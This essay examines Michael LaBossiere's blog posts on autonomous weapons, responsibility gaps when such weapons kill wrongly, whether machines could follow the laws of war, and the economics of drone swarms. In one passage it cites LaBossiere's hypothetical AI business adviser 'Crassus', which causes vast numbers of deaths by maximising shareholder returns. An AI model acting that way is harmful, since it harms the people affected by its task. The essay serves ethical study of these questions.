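# Michael LaBossiere on autonomous weapons and who is responsible when they kill

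## LaBossiere's posts and what they count as an autonomous weapon

Once switched on, an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without human intervention. Philosophers, lawyers and soldiers have argued for more than a decade about whether armies should have such weapons, what the laws of war require of them, and who is responsible when one kills the wrong person. Much of the public argument goes back to an open letter against autonomous weapons that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, released on 28 July 2015. AI and robotics researchers signed it, along with many others.

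Michael LaBossiere is an American philosopher who thinks the letter is mistaken. He received his doctorate from Ohio State University in 1993, started teaching in Florida the same year and has been a full professor since 2009, according to his Florida A&M University staff profile, *Michael C. LaBossiere*. His academic papers are mostly on metaphysics, but he also wrote a chapter on testing the moral status of artificial beings for the Oxford collection *Robot Ethics 2.0* (2017). As a graduate student he was paid to write for the publishers of Dungeons & Dragons and Call of Cthulhu, and he still writes game material, which explains much about his choice of examples.

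### The posts

LaBossiere publishes essays for a general audience on A Philosopher's Blog, which also has a free Substack edition. According to the bookseller's biography in LoveReading's *Books By Michael C. LaBossiere*, he has also written a column called "Philosophical Provocations" in *The Philosophers' Magazine* and on its website. Four of the blog posts are relevant to armed machines.

- The 2015 open letter (17 February 2026). LaBossiere goes through the letter's main arguments, grants that its authors have a reasonable point about proliferation and about a public backlash against AI, and still concludes that they are mistaken.
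- Drone swarms (undated). He considers what happens when large numbers of cheap drones meet a few expensive ships and aircraft, and whether the numbers make a moral difference.
- Police robots (undated). He asks how a machine that patrols on its own should decide whom to watch.
- The Dallas robot bomb (undated, but later than 2016). He asks whether police who can send a machine against a gunman still have a justification for killing him.

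At the end of the February essay, LaBossiere promises that his next piece on the subject will argue in favour of AI weapons. Searches did not find that piece, so the evidence for his view consists mainly of his objections to other people's arguments.

He also often returns to old subjects. In the Dallas essay he says he is looking back at 2016 to see whether his thoughts have changed, and an essay on cyborg beetles revisits something he wrote in 2012. The February essay also looks like a reworking of an older text, though LaBossiere doesn't say it is. It replies point by point to a letter more than ten years after the letter appeared, notes that people can still sign it, and mentions no war or weapon system from the years in between. If it is a reworking, part of the future it discusses has already happened, so readers should treat its remarks about what cheap robotic weapons might do "in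 the future" with some care.

### How LaBossiere argues

He usually argues by analogy. He compares a new technology with an older one whose ethics people have more or less settled, and asks whether any difference between them matters morally. He compares body modification with prosthetic limbs, AI image generators with tax software, and a drone swarm with a single drone. Very often he concludes that the new technology raises a question people have faced before. For example, he argues that swarm technology will spread, as every weapon eventually does, so the ordinary ethics of weapons development applies.

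LaBossiere then raises objections and replies to them. He is generous to the other side and sometimes grants an objection without answering it. This makes the posts pleasant to read, but a reader who wants his considered position has to separate what he asserts from what he only calls reasonable.

The rest of the material comes from fiction and games. He explains swarm tactics through the computer game StarCraft and the board game Ogre, and he borrows a defence against swarms from Dungeons & Dragons, where players use fireballs because killing the creatures one by one takes too long. For real swarms, he substitutes a battery of large automatic shotguns. In the police robot essay he defends this approach, arguing that a speculative setting calms people down and lets them reason about subjects that would otherwise make them angry, as *Star Trek* did with race in the 1960s.

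In an essay on Isaac Asimov's novel *The Naked Sun*, LaBossiere himself gives a reason to be wary of using invented machines as evidence. Science fiction writers have produced thousands of stories, some of which were bound to get something right, and people remember those and forget the others. His fictional cases are therefore most useful for distinguishing concepts, and they tell us little about how a real weapon will perform. The analogies need similar caution, because a new weapon that resembles an old one in one respect may differ in others that nobody has checked. Both points matter for the two examples he uses to explain what an autonomous weapon is.

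### The claw and the land mine

LaBossiere follows the 2015 open letter in defining an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without human intervention. He then gives one fictional example and one real one.

The fictional example is the claw from Philip K. Dick's short story "Second Variety" (1953). Claws are small bladed machines that burrow through the ash of a nuclear war and attack any living thing that is not wearing a protective tab. Automatic underground factories build them and, as the story goes on, begin to make models that pass for human beings.

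LaBossiere's real example is the land mine, which he calls stupid. He gives it only one sentence, but it clarifies the definition more than the claw does. A pressure mine has no computer, and its only sensor is a plate and a spring. Someone buries it and leaves. Months later, a weight presses on the plate and the mine explodes, without any person making a decision at that moment. If this counts as selecting and engaging a target, the definition doesn't require intelligence, and armies have had autonomous weapons for a very long time.

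Does a mine really select its target? One could reply that it does nothing of the sort: the people who laid it made the selection in advance, and what they selected was whoever walks here and weighs enough. The trouble is that the same description fits a far more sophisticated weapon. The people who launch an armed drone with image-recognition software have also made a selection in advance, namely whatever matches this profile inside this area during the next hour. The drone's condition is much more complicated than the mine's, but in both cases a person sets a condition and a mechanism later finds out what meets it. Anyone who wants to let the drone in and keep the mine out needs some further test, and the letter's definition does not contain one. (LaBossiere does not spell this argument out. It is what his example implies.)

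*Autonomous weapons are the moral choice*, published by the Atlantic Council, an American foreign policy think tank, also accepts the wide reading and counts mines as autonomous weapons. It describes a mine as a weapon for which a "human starts the loop". A person designs the detonator to need a certain weight and chooses a spot where the intended targets are likely to step, and from then on the mine is fully autonomous. Michael Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, gives the more modern example of defensive guns already in service that have an automatic mode.

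Yet Horowitz also wrote that lethal autonomous weapon systems did not, in general, exist at the time, so he evidently meant something narrower than any weapon that goes off by itself. The letter's drafters evidently did too. Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable*, published the week after the letter came out, quotes their prediction that such systems would be "feasible within years, not decades", but land mines already existed. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), a post on the American Philosophical Association's Blog of the APA, has a definition that fits this narrower idea better. It limits the term to AI systems that can make decisions about killing soldiers and destroying installations, and act on those decisions, without direct human intervention. This definition excludes land mines because they have no AI.

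On the wide reading, anyone who objects to autonomous weapons merely because a machine kills without a person's approval in the moment must also object to every mine and tripwire. On the narrow reading, an objector can say that AI introduces something new, but must then say what it is. It might be that the weapon, unlike a mine, moves and searches, or that its makers cannot predict what it will treat as a target.

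The wide reading also weakens the letter less than it may seem to. The Future of Life Institute asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control", and both qualifications make the banned class smaller than the class of autonomous weapons the letter defines. A gun that shoots down missiles heading for a ship, for example, is autonomous in its automatic mode but hardly offensive. An example from the larger class therefore doesn't by itself show anything about the weapons the letter proposes to ban.

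Land mines are an awkward precedent for a defender of autonomous weapons. Most governments have renounced anti-personnel mines by treaty, so saying that autonomy is as old as the mine associates it with one of the most widely condemned weapons. A defender could use LaBossiere's word "stupid" to reply that perhaps people hate mines for their stupidity rather than their autonomy.

### Distinction and proportionality

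Two of the laws of war make that suggestion more exact. The first is distinction, which lets soldiers aim attacks at combatants and military objects but never at civilians. If a patrol sees two men on a ridge, one setting up a mortar and the other herding goats, it may shoot the man with the mortar but must not aim at the herdsman.

Proportionality is the rule that expected harm to civilians must not be excessive relative to the military gain. It applies even when the target is lawful. A sniper on the roof of a crowded apartment block is a lawful target, but a commander who brings down the whole block to kill one sniper breaks the rule. The rule does not forbid every civilian death. Commanders have to weigh civilian harm against military gain using what they know at the time, even though the two have no common unit.

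A pressure mine cannot apply distinction or proportionality. It responds to weight, so it cannot tell a farmer from an infantryman. The people who lay it can respect distinction only by choosing where to put it, such as in a fenced strip in front of a military position. They can judge proportionality only when they lay it, and if refugees start using a mined road a month later, the mine will still explode when they step on it. The Atlantic Council contrasts this with the Quickstrike, an American sea mine designed to tell combatants from noncombatants, and infers that smart mines are inherently less likely to hurt noncombatants than older ones.

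That inference is plausible if everything else stays the same. But commanders may be willing to use a discriminating weapon in places where they would never have laid a dumb one, and then the total harm could rise even as the harm per weapon falls. A weapon designed to discriminate may also fail to do so, and only tests or battlefield records can show how often it succeeds.

In the February essay, LaBossiere describes most proposed autonomous weapons as meant to be "precise and discriminating", which is close to distinction, though he does not use the legal vocabulary. He does not discuss proportionality. This omission matters because a machine that recognised every uniform perfectly would still have to judge how many bystander deaths a particular target would justify.

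### Remote control, and two senses of autonomy

Many weapons that people call killer robots are not autonomous. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher and a founding member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, begins an interview with Ethics & International Affairs by distinguishing autonomous weapons from remote-controlled ones. A remote-controlled weapon is uncrewed, but a human operator, who may be on another continent, decides on and carries out every attack.

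LaBossiere draws the same line between remote-controlled and autonomous weapons, based on who makes the decision to attack. He says the machine that carried the Dallas bomb was not properly a robot, because the word implies some autonomy and this device worked like an elaborate radio-controlled toy. A drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself still counts as a remote-controlled weapon if a person decides whether it fires. Size and number don't determine whether a weapon is autonomous, since a drone swarm can be autonomous or under human control. LaBossiere also allows for degrees of autonomy, and the police robots he imagines range from machines that only issue speeding tickets to machines at least as capable as a human officer.

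The word "autonomy" has a second ambiguity, which causes more confusion. Engineers call a system autonomous when it carries out its task without supervision, which is mechanical autonomy. Moral philosophers usually mean something much more demanding, moral autonomy, which is the capacity to choose one's own principles and goals. A soldier has both kinds, since he can clear a building without supervision and can also decide that the war is unjust and refuse to fight. A missile-defence gun in automatic mode has only mechanical autonomy, because it fires without human approval but cannot decide that ships do not deserve protection.

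The definition LaBossiere borrows from the letter covers only mechanical autonomy, as the land mine example shows. He does not set out the two senses of autonomy in these four posts, but he relies on something like that distinction. When he lists the advantages of police robots, he limits the claim that they would be more expendable than human officers to robots "that are not people", and in the Dallas essay he gives the police machine the moral status of property. In his scheme, a machine could therefore act entirely on its own and still be something that somebody owns and uses.

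Of his two examples, the claw is harder to fit into this arrangement. At the start of Dick's story, it is little more than a moving mine that kills whatever lacks the right tab. By the end, the machines are designing their own successors and getting into the bunkers of the people who first built them, disguised as wounded soldiers and lost children. It is then natural to say that they have their own aims. A weapon can meet the letter's definition long before that description fits.

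## Who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills wrongly

In July 2016 a gunman murdered five police officers in Dallas, Texas, after a peaceful protest, and the police killed him with a bomb delivered by a remote-controlled machine. In his essay on the case, LaBossiere first responds that the machine made very little difference. People chose to use it and steered it, so he considers the ethics the same as if an officer had shot the man. He points out that a toy car could have delivered the explosive just as well, and that the United States had already killed many people with drones.

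He then finds a difference after all, which he credits to the philosopher Keith Abney. If the police can send a machine to kill a suspect, they can also send one to subdue him. Police officers may normally kill only when that is the best way to protect themselves or other people. But the machine has "the moral status of property", while even the worst criminal is a human being, and the officer at the controls is in no danger. LaBossiere concludes that lethal force would be unjustified in many situations, and that the police should equip the machine with something less deadly. He makes an exception for cases such as when a hostage-taker would probably kill the hostages if the police tried to subdue him. He also admits that tasers and rubber bullets sometimes kill, and that a robot strong enough to hold a suspect might break his bones.

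I think the claim that the ethics are the same is consistent with the claim that remote control can "radically change the equation", though the two may sound contradictory.

The rule about lethal force stays the same when police use a machine, but the facts change. An officer with a pistol a few metres from a gunman may have a justification for killing him that an officer controlling a machine remotely lacks. LaBossiere never says outright whether the Dallas police acted wrongly. By his principles, that depends on whether the gunman still endangered anyone and whether the police had a realistic way to capture him.

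The argument doesn't carry over to war very well. LaBossiere bases it on the job of the police, who should bring suspects to trial and not behave like "soldiers sent to defeat enemies". Soldiers may normally attack enemy combatants who pose no immediate threat to them, so an operator can be justified in attacking even when he is safe, but his safety does take away an excuse for mistakes. A soldier at a checkpoint who fires on a family in an approaching car can plead that he had two seconds to decide and expected to die, while a drone pilot who makes the same mistake from a thousand miles away can't.

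### What changes without an operator

LaBossiere says the issue would have been different if the police had sent an autonomous robot to kill. His example is ED-209, the armed police machine in the film *RoboCop* (1987). In its best-known scene, ED-209 orders a man in a boardroom to drop his pistol, then shoots him even though he has dropped it. The executive in charge calls this a glitch.

LaBossiere doesn't explain what the difference would be, but comparing the two killings suggests an answer. In Dallas, the officers knew which man the bomb was for. They had reasons for killing him that others could examine afterwards, and they could have called the machine back until the last moment. In the boardroom, the machine killed a man who had just disarmed himself. People had designed it, approved it and switched it on with live ammunition, but none of them intended his death. People usually blame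 someone for a killing because that person intended to kill or was careless about a danger. When an autonomous weapon kills, perhaps nobody intended to kill the person who died, and any carelessness may have occurred long before the killing.

LaBossiere does not say, in any of the posts found, who is to blame for what an autonomous machine does. In his essay on self-driving trucks, he predicts fewer accidents but does not discuss who should answer for those that remain. In the drone swarm essay, he argues that deploying an autonomous swarm is morally permissible exactly when deploying a single autonomous drone is. The number of drones may matter more for blame than for permissibility, because drones that react to one another can behave in ways that no test of a single drone would reveal. Other posts, about programmers, company leaders and what makes something a person, allow some inferences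 about his view of blame.

### Sparrow's argument

A responsibility gap is an alleged situation in which a machine kills wrongly and no one can fairly be held responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the problem for learning machines in general in 2004, and Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turned it into an argument against autonomous weapons. Sparrow counts cruise missiles and torpedoes among existing autonomous weapons, but his argument concerns more sophisticated machines whose choices their makers cannot predict. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered, and does so for reasons of its own rather than because a part has failed. If a human pilot did this, we would call it a war crime and put the pilot on trial.

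His argument has four premises.

1. Soldiers can fight justly only if someone can fairly answer for wrongful deaths.
2. The programmers cannot fairly answer for what such a weapon does.
3. Neither can the commander who sent it into battle.
4. Neither can the machine.

It follows that using the weapon is unjust. Schieman summarises the conclusion as the claim that no autonomous weapon could satisfy *jus in bello*, the part of just war theory that covers conduct during a war, insofar as it requires someone to bear responsibility for unjustified killing. Sparrow supports the first premise by appealing to respect. He argues that the least soldiers owe the people they kill, even enemies, is that somebody takes responsibility for the killing.

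Because Sparrow argues by elimination, critics need to find only one person who can fairly take the blame, or show that nobody has to.

In July 2026 an autonomous drone reportedly killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, and this case makes the premises easier to test. The description leaves out most of what matters for blame, including what "autonomous" means here. With some drones, a pilot picks the target on a screen and software steers only the last stretch of the flight, so that jamming the radio link doesn't save the target. A person has then chosen who dies, and the case is close to Dallas. Other drones search an area and select targets themselves, and only these fit the definition of an autonomous weapon. Even with a drone of this sort, there is no gap in responsibility if the people who launched it wanted to kill civilians, because they are then murderers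 who used an unpredictable weapon.

So take the version that is most favourable to Sparrow. The drone chose its own target, its crew wanted it to hit soldiers, and its software mistook three civilians for soldiers. (These details are assumptions made to test the argument, not findings about what happened in Zaporizhzhia.)

### The programmers

Sparrow has two reasons for excusing the programmers. If they warned the armed forces that the weapon would sometimes attack the wrong people, the forces accepted that risk when they used it. And if the weapon learns, it will make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor wanted. Sparrow compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their adult children do.

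The first reason holds only if the warning was honest and specific. Suppose the developers of the Zaporizhzhia drone had trained it on images of soldiers in open country, then sold it for use over a city without mentioning this. They would be negligent, and the drone's autonomy would not excuse them. LaBossiere makes a similar point about medical software. A program for reading chest X-rays will work less well on women if its developers trained it only on X-rays of men. This can harm patients even if nobody intends it, and he thinks there is a moral duty to correct it with more varied training data and better testing. If the same duty applies to weapons, which is an inference from his essay, developers who neglect it are at fault for the deaths that result.

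His police robot essay seems to support an even simpler answer. There he assumes that a programmed robot's way of making decisions would be "explicitly laid out in the code". If so, an investigator could find the rule that led to a killing and ask who wrote it and who approved it. But image-recognition software generally doesn't contain such rules. Its developers choose examples and a measure of success, and training then adjusts a very large number of internal values, so no line of code tells the drone to attack anyone carrying a long tube. LaBossiere's assumption fits a machine that issues speeding tickets much better than it fits the drone.

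Laurie Blank of Emory University describes a further difficulty, "temporal accountability collapse," according to an article in Responsible Statecraft, an online foreign policy magazine. The classification error happens during training, years before the strike, which makes it hard to link the death to the original human mistake. The article's example is the American "signature strikes" in Pakistan and Yemen, which sometimes targeted men because they were of military age and lived in a particular town. Software trained on records of those campaigns could repeat the mistake without a person firing the weapon.

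This is a serious problem for investigators, but it doesn't make Sparrow's second premise true. An electrician whose bad wiring burns down a house ten years later is still at fault, even if that is hard to prove. The signature strike example is more difficult because hundreds of analysts may have made the original mistake by labelling people as their superiors had told them to, though someone still set the labelling policy.

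### The commander

Sparrow argues for excusing the commander because the commander's orders don't determine what the weapon attacks. The more the weapon chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to punish the commander for those choices.

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, replies that this argument wrongly assumes commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm. He connects his reply to the more general idea that superiors can be morally responsible for what happens under their command. Peter Olsthoorn and Lambèr Royakkers similarly conclude that commanders are normally responsible for military robots that do not learn, as they are for other weapons.

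In the Zaporizhzhia case, an officer presumably chose the area, the time and the kind of target. If the officer had not launched the drone, the three civilians would not have died in that strike. The officer therefore controlled whether the weapon attacked, but not whom it attacked. Whether that is enough to make the officer responsible depends on how much danger the officer could have foreseen. A man who lets a fighting dog loose in a playground is to blame when it bites a child, even though he didn't pick the child. We would judge him much less harshly if the dog had been gentle for ten years and he had every reason to trust it.

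Whether the officer who launches the drone is to blame depends mostly on its test record. An officer who knows that the software often confuses civilians with soldiers, and launches it over a city anyway, is reckless. An officer who relies on a false test certificate may be innocent, but then whoever falsified the certificate is to blame. Someone is responsible in both cases. Sparrow's responsibility gap requires a case in which the developers tested the weapon honestly, the commander kept within its limits, and it still killed the wrong people. Such cases will surely occur, but they are far fewer than wrongful killings by autonomous weapons overall.

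Some philosophers have suggested covering even the remaining cases with a "blank cheque", in which whoever activates the weapon agrees beforehand to answer for everything it does, including what nobody could foresee. Somebody would then always have to answer, and knowing this in advance would give them a strong reason for caution. But agreeing to answer for a death doesn't make an officer guilty of it if no reasonable care would have prevented it. A junior officer under orders may also have little freedom to refuse. The proposal is more convincing as a way to decide who must explain and make amends than whom to punish.

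LaBossiere's posts suggest that more of the responsibility lies higher up the chain of command. In an essay on the killing of Brian Thompson, the head of an American health insurer, he notes that executives justify their pay by saying that they make the big decisions. If that is true, he argues, they also "deserve the largest share of moral accountability" for the deaths their companies cause. In an essay on corporate politics, he says that a company leader's claim to have merely followed the law is as hollow an excuse as "I was just following orders". He would probably blame the minister who adopted the drone and the executive who sold it more than the lieutenant who launched it.

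Sparrow's list of candidates does not include such people separately, so this is a useful addition. One weakness in the inference is that LaBossiere is writing about leaders who profit from policies whose effects they can be expected to know, while a minister may have had no reason to suspect that the drone's software worked badly in cities.

### The machine

Sparrow rejects the last candidate, the drone itself, because he thinks we can hold someone responsible only if we can punish them, and that punishment requires a being that can suffer. If engineers built a machine that could suffer in the right way, its destruction would matter morally too, and sending it to die in place of human soldiers would be much less appealing.

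The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes this premise and argues that future military robots could be blameworthy. That may be true of some future robots, but it doesn't help with a cheap drone that explodes on impact, because nobody could punish the drone afterwards even if it had deserved punishment.

LaBossiere's position seems similar, although he doesn't discuss blame in the relevant posts. In *Alternative AI Doomsday*, he imagines an AI business adviser called Crassus that causes a vast number of deaths by maximising shareholder returns. It does this "without malice or intent" and is as impersonal as a woodchipper, which nobody would blame for a death. But in an essay on whether a machine can be a slave, he argues that a machine that consistently behaved like a person should count as one, since behaviour is also our only evidence that other humans are persons. He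 says no machine can do this yet. Together the two essays suggest that he would not blame today's drones but might blame a machine that passed his test.

Michael Robillard thinks that the search for a guilty machine is confused. *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (Robillard 2017) concludes that there are "no killer robots, just us". His fuller argument, in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, is that the weapon is either a real agent or a human institution in physical form, like a set of office procedures built into metal. If it is an agent, it can bear responsibility and also has rights or interests of its own. If it is an institution, its "decisions" are the accumulated decisions of the people who made and used it. Sparrow's critics and supporters should not combine the two and imagine a machine that truly decides to kill but is responsible for nothing.

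This is a good objection to the way people often describe the gap. The drone in Zaporizhzhia did not make a choice that replaced the human choices. But "just us" doesn't identify which people are responsible. If four hundred people each contributed a small and reasonable decision, human beings may have caused the deaths, yet it may still be unfair to punish any of them. Schieman grants that there is an "obvious sense" in which humans bear responsibility for what lethal robots do. Sparrow could accept that too and still ask which person is responsible.

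### Whether someone must be to blame

In *Just War and Robots’ Killings* (2015), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller dispute the first premise. They accept the just war framework that Sparrow uses and do not simply add up lives saved and lost, but they argue that the crucial question is whether the weapon distributes risk fairly, not who is responsible.

Their reasoning relies on the fact that no engineer can make a bridge or a flood wall that never fails, so societies settle on a tolerable rate of failure. If a town builds a wall to withstand the worst flood expected in two hundred years and a worse one comes, people may drown without anyone being at fault. But the builder is to blame if he used cheap concrete, as is the council if it chose too low a standard.

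Applied to weapons, this identifies who is to blame in most cases and leaves nobody to blame in the rest. Suppose a government permits a drone that wrongly attacks civilians in one launch in a thousand (an invented figure). In ten thousand launches, it should expect about ten wrongful attacks, and the Zaporizhzhia strike might be one of them. But if three of the first hundred launches hit civilians, bad luck is a poor explanation, because with a true rate of one in a thousand and independent failures, that would happen less than once in six thousand series of a hundred launches. Investigators should suspect a defect, a false test result or use in conditions the drone wasn't designed for.

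The comparison with flood walls is limited because people behind a wall benefit from it and may have voted on its height, while civilians at risk from a drone often belong to the other side and had no say. This is why the fairness of the risk matters so much in Simpson and Müller's argument, which holds that a government should not make its own soldiers safer by exposing civilians to more danger. Whether autonomous weapons would make fewer mistakes than soldiers is a separate and partly empirical question.

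It is also uncomfortable to expect ten wrongful attacks and then call each of them nobody's fault. The officials knew that some people would die, even if they didn't know who. It seems reasonable that they must answer for the rate they chose, even if no one deserves punishment for a particular death. That gives Sparrow part of what he wants, because someone has to face the families in Zaporizhzhia, explain the decision and compensate them. It doesn't give him a culprit for every killing, but armies have never had that with artillery either, where a faulty fuse can send a shell into a village.

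If this is right, people create the worst gaps. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a chapter published in May 2026 by an American defence studies centre, takes this view.

According to *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, any accountability gap comes from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice" and is not inherent in AI. That probably isn't true of every gap, given the honest failures that Simpson and Müller describe. But an armed force can choose whether to store the drone's camera footage, record who approved each version of the software and for what terrain, and count the wrongful strikes. Without those records, nobody can tell an honest failure from a reckless launch or a fraudulent test.

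LaBossiere's comments on health insurers give a reason to expect that some institutions will prefer not to know who is responsible. He writes that corporations exist largely to concentrate wealth at the top "while distributing legal accountability", and he insists that moral accountability is different. If the remark also applies to arms manufacturers and defence ministries, a court's failure to find anyone guilty after a strike like the one in Zaporizhzhia would not show that no one was morally responsible.

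## Whether machines would fight more lawfully, and whether they would make war easier

If autonomous weapons killed far fewer civilians than soldiers do, people would be less troubled by the rare killing that is nobody's fault. LaBossiere's missing essay in favour of AI weapons might have argued this. The closest substitutes are his essay on police robots and another undated post about building ethics into military robots.

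### From policing to war

LaBossiere expects police robots to have several advantages over human officers. They would be tougher and easier to repair, they probably wouldn't get tired or bored, and their work would be unlikely to suffer from corruption or personal problems such as a messy divorce. They might also be more objective, and he spends most of the essay examining whether they would be.

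A robot on patrol would have to distinguish children playing cops and robbers from people hurting one another, and a couple arguing in public from an assault. It would also need some profile of whom to watch. LaBossiere does not object to profiles based on behaviour, such as sticking to the shadows and studying houses that look empty. He is much more worried about profiles based on age, ethnicity or religion, even accurate ones, and notes that the reasoning behind them can be circular. People who defend the high arrest rate of black Americans say that black Americans commit more crimes, and when asked for proof they point to the arrests.

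Tirelessness matters even more in war than in policing, since few police shifts are like the firefight Ramos (2026) describes in *We Shot the Wrong People*. In August 2009, an American Ranger platoon in the mountains of Afghanistan was twenty hours into fighting that lasted twenty-seven. Ramos acknowledges a terrible mistake in the title, but still argues for human judgement rather than handing the job to machines.

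Incorruptibility carries over only in part. A drone won't avenge a dead friend, but the people who choose its targets might.

The hope that machines will be objective transfers least well from policing to war, because a weapon that picks the wrong person may kill them, whereas a police robot that watches the wrong person only wastes some time. Suppose a town has 10,000 people, 100 of them fighters, and software classifies both fighters and civilians correctly 99 per cent of the time. It would identify 99 of the fighters but also mistake 99 of the 9,900 civilians for fighters, so half of the people it would attack are civilians. On a stretch of front where nearly everybody is a soldier, the same software would make hardly any such mistakes. LaBossiere's circle can also reappear if the software learns from records of signature strikes and treats men whom analysts only presumed to be fighters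 as confirmed examples.

### Arkin's standard

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist whose research the US Army helped to fund, thinks a military robot only has to behave better than human soldiers, not perfectly. In the conclusion of his report, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduces in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, Arkin sets the goal of robots that obey the laws of war and "outperform human soldiers" ethically. He calls the report's first steps towards this "very preliminary".

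Schieman explains that Arkin's evidence about soldiers includes a US Army mental health survey of troops back from Iraq, which found permissive attitudes towards abuse and torture. Schieman is a critic, but grants that it is hard to imagine a better moral reason for autonomous weapons than reducing avoidable harm.

The survey suggests that soldiers' conduct could improve a lot, but it measured attitudes and offers no evidence about machines. The comparison depends on how often soldiers and machines kill the wrong people in similar fighting. It also depends on which soldiers are compared, because a machine could more easily outperform a frightened rifleman than a rested operator watching a video feed from a safe room.

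LaBossiere's post on military robots describes much the same project in three steps. The armed forces choose the rules, which in practice would be the accepted ethics and law of war. Engineers translate each rule into behaviour the robot's sensors can detect, then write the code. His example is a line of code that stops the robot from firing if a human is unarmed. He adds that making the robot recognise weapons would be a programming feat, and that people would probably die in the process.

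He doesn't think the result would be an ethical robot. A robot that spares an unarmed man because of its code is no more ethical than a supermarket door is polite when it opens for people. But he says that anyone facing such a machine will mainly want to know whether it is going to kill them. This makes his view easy to combine with Arkin's, since both can judge the robot by what it does.

*In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* claims that a drone built on Arkin's model would not have fired on the hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, where an American gunship killed 42 people in October 2015. This is less certain than it sounds, because the American military's inquiry found that the crew had taken off in a hurry without the list of protected sites and that their communications then failed. A drone with the list in its memory would presumably have held its fire, but one launched in the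 same hurry without the list would have had to recognise a hospital by itself.

### Rules that need judgement

Schieman's main doubt is whether a machine can follow the laws of war at all, because following a rule takes judgement. LaBossiere's second step shows the problem. Soldiers must accept a surrender, so engineers need a description of surrender that a camera can check, perhaps raised hands and no weapon. That description would exclude a wounded man who can't raise his arms and include a man who is only pretending to surrender. LaBossiere expects clever enemies to try this trick so that they can get close and destroy the robot. Engineers can add a rule for each case, but the new rule will contain words like "wounded" or "pretending" that need rules of their own.

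This argument works well against a robot with explicit rules, which is the kind LaBossiere has in mind. It is less decisive against trained software, which doesn't need a written definition. But without a definition to read, testers have to find out by trial which cases the software includes.

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that autonomous weapons could be morally and legally better than human combatants, whose flaws he wants critics to acknowledge. He also complains that critics describe a weapon as "deciding" to kill when it decides nothing. LaBossiere's remark about the supermarket door shows that he agrees with Heller on this point. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a commentary on Heller's article, replies that one can doubt the machines without having great faith in humanity. It says the laws of war are flawed too, and were designed around human capacities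 and limits. It also argues that even if the machine decides nothing, it changes what humans decide. For example, an officer who used to choose a target may now choose only the area and time of an attack.

The first reply is stronger than it may look. To the extent that proportionality works, it works because commanders share a rough sense of what is excessive. Soldiers who misunderstand a vague rule do so in different ways, and some hesitate, whereas a thousand drones with the same software can all make the same mistake at once. But engineers can also correct all the drones with one update, which no army has been able to do with its soldiers. So the reply gives a good reason to test the software thoroughly before wide use, but it doesn't show that the software could never comply.

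LaBossiere himself raises a greater difficulty. The robot's ethics would only be code, so a commander could switch the limits off, "selectively (or not so selectively)", and a government could order robots built without them. Soldiers ordered to shoot prisoners sometimes refuse or tell a journalist. Machines might therefore behave better than people in armed forces that want to obey the law, but they would remove one of the few obstacles to a massacre for forces that want one.

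### Evidence from real weapons

Test results could settle much of this, but *Real Life Terminators* (Blaxell, 2022) notes that data on how precise these weapons are is hard to find. Defensive systems have the longest record. Vincent Müller's *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News* describes the American Phalanx gun, which attacks incoming missiles, and a German vehicle-protection system that reacts in under 400 milliseconds, too fast for a person to approve each shot. But these systems are built to stop incoming weapons, so their record shows little about the harder task of telling civilians from combatants.

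Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, reports what was probably the first killing of people by autonomous drones. About two years ago, a swarm of ten hit a field near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine and killed at least two combatants. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets and that, in the selected area, "we know everything will be dead". If he meant this literally, it was mostly the people who picked the field who distinguished soldiers from civilians, much as a careful mine-layer does.

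Ten drones are also far too few to establish an error rate, even if none of them harmed a civilian. If a quarter of such drones would normally attack a civilian, ten separate trials would still produce no such attack more than one time in twenty. Counting these drones as separate trials is generous, because they attacked the same field together. To show with similar confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, testers would need about 3,000 launches without a wrongful attack. The three civilian deaths in Zaporizhzhia don't establish a rate either without a count of how many similar drones flew, and comparing the drones with artillery would require an estimate of the harm artillery would have done instead.

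Arkin's standard is reasonable, but no one has yet publicly shown that an autonomous weapon can meet it in a place full of civilians.

### Cheap swarms and expensive targets

LaBossiere's essay on drone swarms is about price. He imagines $12,000 worth of drones taking down a $12,000,000 fighter jet. The main expense would be the software that coordinates the drones, and after that a factory could make the drones cheaply.

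At those prices the target is worth a thousand times as much as the swarm, so the attacker breaks even if one swarm in a thousand succeeds. A thousand swarms cost $12 million, and on average they destroy one jet worth $12 million. If one in a hundred succeeds, the attacker destroys ten dollars' worth of aircraft for every dollar spent. (These are averages. At one in a thousand, an attacker who sends a thousand swarms still has about a 37 per cent chance of hitting nothing.)

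The defender also has to pay for ammunition. LaBossiere notes that air defences mostly fire missiles, which will probably cost more than the drones they destroy. If it takes $50,000 of missiles to stop each swarm, an invented figure, the attacker spends less than the defender even without hitting a jet. He therefore expects the advantage to last only until someone builds cheap weapons that cover a wide area, such as his automatic shotguns. Suppose these stop a swarm for $500 and let through one in ten thousand. The attacker then spends $12,000 to cost the defender about $1,700. Jamming would also help because, as LaBossiere points out, even autonomous drones that don't need a radio link to an operator still have to coordinate with each other.

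The debate over a ban covers what terrorists might do once the software spreads by hacking, theft or sale. The spread could also help poor countries defend themselves, because swarms of their own could sink an invader's very expensive ships. Cheap drones make attacking cheaper, but they can also make being attacked less ruinous for the weaker side, and a government that knows this may decide not to invade.

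LaBossiere's claim that an autonomous swarm is morally no different from a single autonomous drone is plausible for one attack on one target, but the number of drones can also affect whether a war happens. No government goes to war because it owns one drone, but with a hundred thousand it may be able to fight without an army.

### Money and soldiers' lives

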